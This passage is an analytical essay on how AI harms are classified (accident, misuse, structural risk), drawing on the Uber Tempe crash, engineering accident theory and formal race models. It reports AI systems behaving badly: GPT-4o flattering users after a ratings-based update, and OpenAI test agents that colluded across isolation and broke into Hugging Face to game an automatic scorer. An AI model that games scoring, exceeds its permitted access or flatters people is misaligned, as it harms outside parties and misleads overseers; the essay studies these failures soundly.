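Clarke was replying to David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who had objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident. Krueger found it hard to imagine that the engineers did not realise the car would be less safe.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, extended the complaint to existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Krueger expects developers to deploy AI recklessly, without considering the harm to everyone else, unless regulation stops them. Krueger argued that calling a resulting disaster an "accident" would suggest that nobody could have predicted it, when the danger was obvious and people didn't take it seriously enough. Calling it "misuse" would wrongly suggest that someone wanted the disaster. Krueger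 wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it in return for a large personal benefit.

The post opens by claiming that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". It then recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer, although their post explains why such claims about proportions make little sense.

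Many of the 41 comments under Krueger's post are about what "accident" means. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, associated the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, mentioned the presidential commission on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. The commission had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu sided with Krueger, saying that people who work on road safety are giving up the word because it sounds like an excuse.

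Shah also thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse than "accident" did, because it suggests that the structure was at fault and that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them towards less caution. Both worries seem right, since a company can excuse a failure by calling it unforeseeable or by saying that competition left it no choice.

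Seb Farquhar, also an AI safety researcher, thought Krueger and Wentworth could both be right, since harm that is negligent but unintended lies somewhere between accident and misuse. The law has names for the steps in between, which Krueger later listed under Clarke and Whittlestone's post:

| Legal grade | What the person knew |
|---|---|
| Intent (roughly, misuse) | Wanted the harm |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect |
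| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

The maker of the cleaning robot that failed its test on stairs was at least reckless. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of falling on someone. The risk to any one customer is small, but a maker that sells 50,000 robots should expect five such falls a year, and if the falls are independent, the chance of none is under 1%. For the customers as a group, the harm is close to a known side effect. But these grades of fault depend on what the maker knew and leave out why it went ahead, so a careless monopolist and a small firm afraid of its rivals could both be reckless.

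### Unintended and intended catastrophe

Byrnes defended the word "accident" on other grounds, arguing that writers need a short way to distinguish two cases. An AI system might kill everyone even though the people who switched it on did not want that, or because they did. Byrnes found that newcomers tend to assume the second case, even after hearing many times that the subject is the first, because an evil person with a powerful machine is easier to imagine.

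Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the underlying concepts "very natural", whatever they are called, because developers either intended the bad outcome or they didn't. Bensinger would also call it an accident if a would-be dictator's AI escaped control, because the dictator's wishes make no difference once the AI ignores them. When another commenter proposed the word "recklessness" instead, Bensinger answered that researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

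Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that the developers sought an outcome or merely could predict it, and suggested that "unintentional" would usually be a better word than "accident". Krueger insisted that a known side effect is not an accident, but conceded that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had used the distinction to make Byrnes's point and that it was "likely a useful simplification in that context". Krueger objected to using the distinction as a general framework for understanding the risk. The 2016 paper never presented it as one, since abuse was only one of several subjects it set aside.

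By the end, Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy. Byrnes gave the counterexample of a war in which each side tells its AI to win and the resulting fighting kills everyone. Both AIs would be doing what their generals asked, so this would not be an accident in Byrnes's sense, and neither side would have to be bad actors.

### What engineers mean by an accident

Safety engineers mostly use the word "accident" as Wentworth and Shah do. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, defined an accident in 1995 as an undesired and unplanned event that causes at least a specified level of loss. Ladkin quotes her definition as including the words "but not necessarily unexpected". Section 2 of the 2016 paper uses a narrower definition, which requires the results to be unexpected.

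Leveson's lecture slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, stretch the term "accident" further to include pollution, a delayed product launch, and even losses that somebody causes on purpose. By that definition, a burglar who reprograms a cleaning robot would also cause an accident, and accidents could no longer be contrasted with misuse. Some safety researchers do require an accident to be unexpected. But *Accidents*, by the professional engineering body IEEE, also treats accidents as products of "system conditions rather than isolated failures", so managers, budgets and deadlines can count among the causes.

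After the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of this kind. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises it. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly changes others. In a system with both properties, small independent failures can combine and spread before the operators work out what is happening. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable, or "normal", and that people should not build these systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

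Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's view too pessimistic. Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds parts and therefore complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the links between parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

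Perrow and the 2019 article use "structure" differently. Perrow was concerned with how the parts of a system fit together, so a single operator with no rivals could have a normal accident, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe were concerned with the incentives of many actors. Dulac and colleagues connect the two when they write that designers often choose complex, tightly coupled systems for functionality and efficiency. A simpler design can usually achieve the same basic goals, so someone has to decide how much performance to give up for safety, and competition can influence that decision.

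Pressures other than competition can also make an organisation hurry. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a milestone in building the space station. Dulac and colleagues describe an agency under pressure from the government's budget office to justify its existence. More flights helped it win funding but left less time for maintenance and testing. No rival company was threatening to take the shuttle's customers. The example supports the view that organisations cause accidents, but it also shows that hurry alone is not evidence of competition.

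Safety engineers had also criticised narrow explanations of accidents well before 2019. Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, argued that models which describe an accident as a chain of events are open to bias and poor at recognising management and cultural factors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give much the same warning against looking only at the last link in the chain. They mainly added the claim that, when many actors are involved, one organisation may be unable to reduce the risk by improving itself.

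### What remains after the argument over the word

Byrnes suggested testing how much of the disagreement was about wording by replacing "accident", in any text Krueger objected to, with a long phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the AI's code did not specifically intend or want. Krueger said the text would still be objectionable, because the phrase still implies one program that somebody switches on. That excludes disasters that come from many systems and many decisions.

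They also disagreed about what the world most needs. Byrnes had drawn a chart in which one team tries to build one very capable AI without causing a catastrophe, and wanted researchers to write, in effect, a manual for doing so. Krueger objected that the chart separates following the manual from getting people to coordinate, and said that people could agree not to build dangerous systems at all. Krueger thought "never build it" would be an easier rule to agree on than "don't build it until it is safe". Byrnes doubted that anyone could delay the technology forever, in which case people would eventually need the manual.

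The disagreement depends on how many developers would use a safe method if it slowed them down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 20% chance of finding such a method and could raise it to 80% with much more technical work. If 90% of developers would use the method, the expected share of systems built safely rises from 18% to 72%. If only 10% would use it, the share rises from 2% to 8%. Technical research helps far more in the first case, while in the second, a rule requiring everyone to use the method would help more than the research. The rule would help little in either case if nobody had found a method. The choice of terms can't settle which case is closer to reality, and neither Byrnes nor Krueger offered evidence about it.

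### Two classifications that make room for incentives

Two papers from June 2023 go beyond the usual pair. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to society as a whole by asking who is accountable and what they expected. They cite both the 2016 paper and the 2019 article. Their decision tree has five questions:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from *diffusion of responsibility*.
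2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, they showed *willful indifference*.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If so, this is *state weaponization*, and if not, *criminal weaponization*.

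Because every question has a yes or no answer, every such harm fits somewhere in the tree. Critch and Russell point out that covering every harm is not very useful by itself, since one could also divide harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Their tree is useful because it separates cases that call for different remedies. Most accidents of the kind "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes belong under "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected", where Critch and Russell recommend technical work, including the limits on side effects that the 2016 paper explored. Krueger's reckless developer belongs under willful indifference, for which they recommend audits, industry standards and AI systems that an auditor can understand.

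Critch and Russell's real example of diffusion of responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. Critch and Russell also imagine fully automated companies that outcompete those with human managers, then trade mostly with each other until nothing obliges them to serve people. This story contains much of the later argument about gradual disempowerment. For harms like these, they propose regulators who can monitor interactions among many systems, since no single company may be able to notice the problem.

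In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) instead list four sources of risk, each with a different type of cause: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Google DeepMind likewise lists structural risks separately from misuse, misalignment and mistakes.

In this scheme, "accidental" now has something close to its engineering sense. It covers leaks, weak safety culture and managers who suppress concerns, with Chernobyl and the Challenger shuttle among the precedents. Reward hacking, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classed as an accident in 2016, is listed under rogue AIs as "proxy gaming", with an internal cause. So two researchers who both say they work on accidents could now mean almost entirely different things.

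The example of the five firms that sell hospitals software for ranking emergency patients illustrates how the classifications differ. It assumes that enough hospitals use the software for the harm to matter to a whole society.

| What happens | Critch and Russell | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One firm trains its software on a poor measure of urgency, and nobody suspects a problem | Worse than expected | Rogue AIs, as proxy gaming, though the software is hardly rogue |
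| One firm's tests reveal the fault, and its managers suppress the result | Willful indifference | Organisational risks |
| All five firms release hurried versions for fear of losing hospitals | Diffusion of responsibility, or willful indifference by each firm | AI race |
| A criminal gang builds altered software to harm patients | Criminal weaponization | Malicious use |

The third case could go in two places in Critch and Russell's tree because the first question does not specify what "the technology" is. If it means ranking software in general, no single firm is accountable for it. If it means one firm's product, that firm is accountable, and it was indifferent if it expected the harm. The one-agent test has the same difficulty, since a person can be to blame for a decision even when a different decision would hardly have changed the total harm.

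Hendrycks and colleagues name competition explicitly, but their categories describe causes that can work together. If the managers in the second case suppressed the result because a rival was about to launch, an AI race contributed to an organisational failure. Under Critch and Russell's tree, the managers would count as indifferent whether they feared the rival or just wanted a bonus. An investigator would need the firm's test records and the messages its managers sent before the release to determine their motive.

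## What investigations of real failures found

Investigators usually examine serious harm done by an AI system, and their findings may show whether the cause lay in the design, the organisation or the competition. A design cause is a fault in the objective, the data or the software. An organisational cause is managers doing too little about a danger they knew of or could easily have discovered. To show a competitive cause, an investigator also needs evidence that managers did too little because they feared a rival might otherwise gain, and few investigators have asked about that motive.

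The best-documented case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made it their main example of pressure causing what looks like a technical accident, but they wrote in February 2019 and relied on press reports. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report nine months later, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

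### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own driving system, which combined radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. At about ten at night, the car was going 44 mph on a lit road when a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road where there was no crosswalk.

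| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classed her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 | Classed her as an unknown object that was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her |
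| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle directly in its path, recognised an emergency and held back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph after tracking her for more than five seconds without classifying her as a pedestrian. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, so people in the company knew about this danger.

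These are design faults, but they fit the 2016 paper only loosely. Engineers had written poor rules for what to do with the labels, which would fall under implementation errors in the paper's introduction, if anywhere. The system was not optimizing a badly chosen reward or taking a risk in order to learn.

### Why the car did not brake

Two separate braking systems could have acted, and accounts of the crash often run them together.

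Uber's own system waited one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. The delay gave the system time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator during that second. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car swerve or brake violently unnecessarily. After the delay, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it slowed only gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

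The delay probably mattered less than the late recognition. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at the permitted maximum from that instant would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. If the software had worked out her path two seconds sooner, the same gentle build-up would have stopped the car well short of her. (These are rough calculations from the recorded speeds.)

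The other system was Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo both said that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize between two conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 versions of how the woman might have moved. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The technical obstacle was real but not very hard to remove. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system switched on.

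### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB therefore named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

Investigators listed the company's failings as contributing causes. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, with no experience in that role. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. The company knew phones were a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using them,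 and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. In autumn 2017, it also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

Investigators traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. They also blamed automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that almost always works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes her as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. That seems about half right, since she broke a rule she knew, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly and then removed the colleague who might have noticed.

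### Where the 2019 account goes beyond the findings

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

The official findings support part of this. Uber deliberately disabled Volvo's automatic braking and restricted its own. But "early enough" is misleading, because the software detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact and recognised a collision course only 1.2 seconds before. By then, Uber's system could not have prevented the crash even if it had braked without delay. Volvo's might have, but the documented reason for disabling it was to avoid radar interference and conflicting commands. The 2019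 article corrects the commentators who first blamed the car's poor vision, but they were closer to the truth than the article suggests.

None of the 19 findings mentions competitors, the market, careers or the chief executive. Fear of false alarms is compatible with the press account, because a car that often brakes for no reason looks bad. But such braking is also unpleasant for passengers and can be dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind, and needless hard braking would make such collisions more likely. Investigators did not establish how much each of these concerns influenced the engineers.

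| Finding | What it best supports | Evidence of competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The software forgot her path and had no provision for jaywalkers | Design | None |
| The system delayed emergency braking and would not brake hard to soften a crash | Design, and a company willing to rely on the operator | Press reports of engineers afraid of looking bad; Uber cited false alarms |
| Uber switched off Volvo's brake | Design | None |
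| Uber put one operator in each car instead of two | Organisation | Uber said it allowed more test cars, but not why it wanted them |
| Nobody regularly checked the cameras, and nobody managed safety full time | Organisation | None |
| Arizona required no application to test with an operator in the car | Weak regulation | None, though every developer could test there on the same terms |

The change to a single operator comes closest to supporting the explanation that competitive pressure was the cause. More cars on the road meant more data and faster development, which a company racing its rivals would want. But a company with no rivals would also want this if it were spending heavily on a product it could not yet sell.

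The NTSB did not mention competitive pressure, but that does not count much against the 2019 account. The agency looks for causes that lead to safety recommendations and does not assign blame. Its team covered the road, the vehicle, human performance and company operations, and had no obvious reason to ask what executives feared from their competitors. Still, it examined the company's safety culture at length, and it would have been natural to mention a deadline or a threat of closure there. The competitive explanation of Tempe remains plausible but unconfirmed.

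The Tempe crash is also a poor example of structural risk by the article's own one-agent test. An attentive operator or Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented it, and Uber could have arranged for either without its rivals' agreement. When the NTSB published its report, all the developers testing in Pennsylvania had two operators in each car, even though applying for a permit there was voluntary. Competition evidently didn't stop them from taking this precaution, at least after a death had shown the danger of carelessness.

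Board member Bruce Landsberg wrote in an added statement that the event "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and this crash was predictable. Krueger made much the same complaint about the word "accident" in 2023.

### Three of the five problems against real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the 2016 paper more broadly. They took three of its five problems, looked for a real case that fitted each description, and asked what the description missed.

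To illustrate the problem of safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose the Tempe crash and an earlier one near Williston, Florida. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky and drove into it, killing the driver. Raji and Dobbe argue that such products were in effect undergoing a public trial and that everyone should have expected them to fail, so what mattered was the protection around them. In both cars a human could override the machine at any moment, and the override worked as designed, but the human wasn't ready to use it. A researcher who studied only whether the system could be interrupted would therefore have missed the problem.

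The cases do not fit the heading very well, because neither car was trying out actions to learn from them. The companies were experimenting by putting unfinished systems on public roads to collect data, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has no category for that.

The problem behind the Williston crash may have gone beyond one firm. After the crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of similar systems to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention. If they shared the same weakness, they might all have been hurrying to match one another, or they might equally have bought similar sensors and made the same mistaken assumption about drivers.

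Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is Netflix, which released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. Subscribers sued over their privacy, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. The harm came from a company compromising other people's privacy to gain accuracy, rather than from an AI agent disturbing something its designer forgot to mention. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down if American law had not given video records unusually strong protection. They point to screen addiction, where the legal risk is smaller and companies have changed less. The Netflix case is evidence about incentives, since the people harmed had no part in the decision, but not about competition, because Netflix would have wanted better recommendations even without rivals.

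Their third case, for scalable oversight, is IBM's Watson, which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million and five years trying to turn into a tool for advising on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four patients were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project failed, but the doctors' oversight was fairly successful, because none of them trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient before the project closed.

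Raji and Dobbe conclude that real failures come from how systems, users and institutions interact, and that investigators "hardly ever" attribute them to a technical malfunction. The first claim is well supported for Tempe and Williston. The second is about frequency, which four cases picked to fit a description cannot establish. Raji and Dobbe also left out reward hacking and distributional shift, arguably the two problems that technical explanations fit best. They overstate their strongest case by calling Uber's safety culture the official cause of the Tempe crash. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed the effects of Uber's safety culture as contributing factors.

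### Older disasters as a guide

Kroll and colleagues reviewed decades of research on a wider range of disasters, including Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and Boeing's 737 MAX, and listed conditions that tend to come before them. Two of these relate to competition. One is incentives that reward growth and speed over caution. Their main example is Boeing, where business pressure suppressed safety work on a new flight-control system. The other is a permanent culture of rush, in which every delay reduces the safety margin. They see the same rush in AI companies, which release models in quick succession and describe their work as a race.

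Their examples of rush come from organisations with no commercial rivals. At Chernobyl, Soviet leaders wanted nuclear plants built faster, and on the night of the disaster the operators had put off a safety test for hours so that nearby factories could meet their production quotas. The US Navy cut short the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which later sank, because of the demands of the Cold War. The *Scorpion* case involves rivalry between states, but a government's production plan is enough to explain the rush at Chernobyl.

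They cite the Uber crash as a case of designers shifting responsibility onto operators, not as an example of incentives or rush. For AI, then, the link between racing and disaster rests on analogy with other industries. The analogy is reasonable, since software engineers respond to deadlines much as other engineers do, but it is weaker evidence than an investigation that traced a harm to a race.

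Some of their AI evidence even supports the 2016 paper. An American health system used a model to decide which patients needed extra care, and the model used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Black patients had received less care than others with the same conditions, so their care had cost less and the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias but still chose the wrong measure. The failure came from a badly specified objective, and there is no sign that anyone cut corners.

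### The sycophancy rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it had become sycophantic. It flattered them, praised poor ideas and encouraged impulses it should have questioned. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published its own account, "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy".

The technical failure was an example of Goodhart's law, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates with a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach. OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

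In the days before launch, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it relied on the favourable results and launched. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would treat such behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

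OpenAI does not mention competitors. Competition may have played a part, since a company fighting for users has a strong incentive to train on what users like and to trust a trial in which they seem pleased. But that is an inference, and a company writing about its own mistake is unlikely to admit that it rushed. Seven suits filed in California claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). That claim concerns the model's release, almost a year before the April update. In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs went further and alleged that an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" drove a long list of harms from ChatGPT. These are allegations by parties who want to win a case, but they concern motive, and a trial could bring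 out internal messages that would help to establish it.

The facts known so far suggest that the failure came from a poor reward signal and a poor launch decision. OpenAI reversed the decision within days, without waiting for any other company to do the same.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the incident. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

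The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. An unintended flaw in the test had made many of their tasks impossible, so they looked for a general way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

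This is reward hacking. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described the motive ten years earlier, in 2016, but not the scale. Its examples involve one agent and one reward, whereas some of these agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one assigned work to hundreds of others.

Some evidence also supports the organisational explanation. The agents communicated through a shared internal service that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. Their message board had been active for more than two days before the attack began on 11 July, which raises the question of who, if anyone, was monitoring it.

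METR reported nothing about competition, and its terms of reference made that almost certain. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information, though the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's planned remedies. METR stands by its conclusions but admits it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It has since called for fuller inquiries, which according to The Decoder would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour. That would settle more of the design question, but someone would still have to ask why OpenAI ran these tests with such weak barriers and whether a release date was a factor.

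A coalition of 15 states contends that the model ran without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards". Because foreseeability is a test of negligence, California could win without showing that OpenAI was under competitive pressure from Google or Anthropic, and OpenAI could hardly use such pressure as a defence.

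OpenAI was already subject to some outside rules when the break-in happened. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes a binding agreement from the previous year that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

### Races as an old problem

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that if competition did contribute to some of these failures, that would be nothing new, and societies know how to deal with it. Companies in American meatpacking, garment making, mining, steamboats and early aviation raced to the bottom on safety because other people bore the cost of injuries, and because customers and workers could not easily judge the safety of products and factories.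 These races ended once inspections, liability and safety labels made companies bear that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI races to differ between sectors, and they want each sector's regulators to handle its own. Their argument does not cover military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously and published a good deal of safety data, leads the industry. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its permission to operate driverless cars in California after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and then closed. Uber had a lax safety culture and eventually sold its self-driving unit. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but the outcome is still undecided. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to success in the industry, and that regulators played a small but useful part through the threat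 of withdrawing a licence.

If they are right, competitive pressure in this industry favoured safety in the long run, and Uber misjudged its own interests. Consistent with this, the NTSB report noted that by 2019 Waymo was the only company with a Californian permit to test cars with nobody inside, and that it had not yet used the permit.

But four companies are a small sample, and the causation could run the other way. Waymo started early and had the backing of Google's parent company, so it could wait. Dafoe's account of competitive pressure predicts the same pattern, since a company far ahead gains little by skipping precautions. The correction was also slow: Uber changed its practices after one of its test cars killed someone, and 20 months later Arizona still let other developers test as Uber had.

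Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge an exception in social media, where companies have competed to make their feeds more absorbing and neither the market nor regulators have done much about the suspected harm. Researchers still disagree about whether social media caused the harm at all, whereas after a car crash everyone can see who was hurt and whose car did it. The sycophancy case falls somewhere in between. Users preferred the flattering model in the trial, so the market signal favored flattery. The flattery then became so blatant that users complained within days, though a subtler version might have stayed in use.

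Zwetsloot and Dafoe also recommended regulation and liability within countries, so the disagreement with them is narrower than it looks. It is more about whether AI needs a new way of thinking about risk, and about what happens between countries, where no inspector can withdraw a licence.

### What cases cannot show

Investigators judge decisions already knowing the outcome. After the Tempe crash, it seemed obvious that software for city streets should allow for jaywalkers. Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the same 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. This was very weak evidence that the system was good enough, though it must have felt strong. The trips totaled 560,000 miles, and American drivers cause roughly one death every 90 million miles, so a system many times more dangerous than a human driver would most likely have completed them without a death too. Managers who trusted that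 record were wrong, but they need not have been reckless or afraid of a rival.

Selection is a worse problem, because people investigate failures, and mostly the spectacular ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 AI projects are rushed and 200 are not, and that each has a 1% chance of a serious failure. Investigators would study ten failures and find that eight came from rushed projects. They might well conclude that rushing was the main cause, although in this example it makes no difference. If the unrushed projects failed only a quarter as often, rushing would matter a great deal, but the eight reports on rushed projects would be the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how often unrushed projects fail, which reports on individual failures don't include.

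These cases also don't include a company under less competitive pressure. Uber, Waymo, Cruise and Tesla developed their cars in the same years and for much the same market. The closest comparison is Uber before and after it removed the second operator, but a single death, five months after the change, is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

Better comparative data would help, but competition can distort that data too. California makes developers report how often their test cars hand control back to a human or a human takes over. The NTSB cites the criticism that a developer can improve its figure by letting the system drive for longer before it hands back control. A company that does this will look safer than its more careful rivals until it has an accident.

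## What formal models of AI races show

A company may fear a disaster and still run a serious risk of causing one if caution would let a rival win. Economists and other researchers have built mathematical models of this situation. The models are useful for working out when racing would be rational, and how much difference a cautious company, a better safety technique or a common rule would then make. They can't show that AI companies behave this way.

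In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, almost three years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016. Bostrom's warnings were among the influences on the later paper, so its authors could have known of this formal account of how competition erodes safety, but the dates don't show that they had read it.

### How a race wears down safety

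In this model each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the levels of safety the other teams chose.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where *enmity*, e, is how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. No team considers any outcome worse than a disaster, so every team wants to avoid one.

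Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The rival can win only if its safety is at least 0.2 lower than the leader's, so it compares what it would get by cutting safety that far with what it would get by losing.

| Leader's safety | Rival's payoff if it undercuts and wins | Rival's payoff if the leader wins | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
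| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Undercuts |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Undercuts |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Undercuts |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Stops |

The leader prefers winning to losing, so it matches each of the rival's cuts in safety with its own. The cutting ends when the rival no longer gains from it. If the lead is Δ, that happens when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here it is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. At an enmity of 1, the rival gets nothing from the leader's success and keeps cutting until it has no safety left. This leaves the leader's safety at 0.2 and the chance of disaster at 80%.

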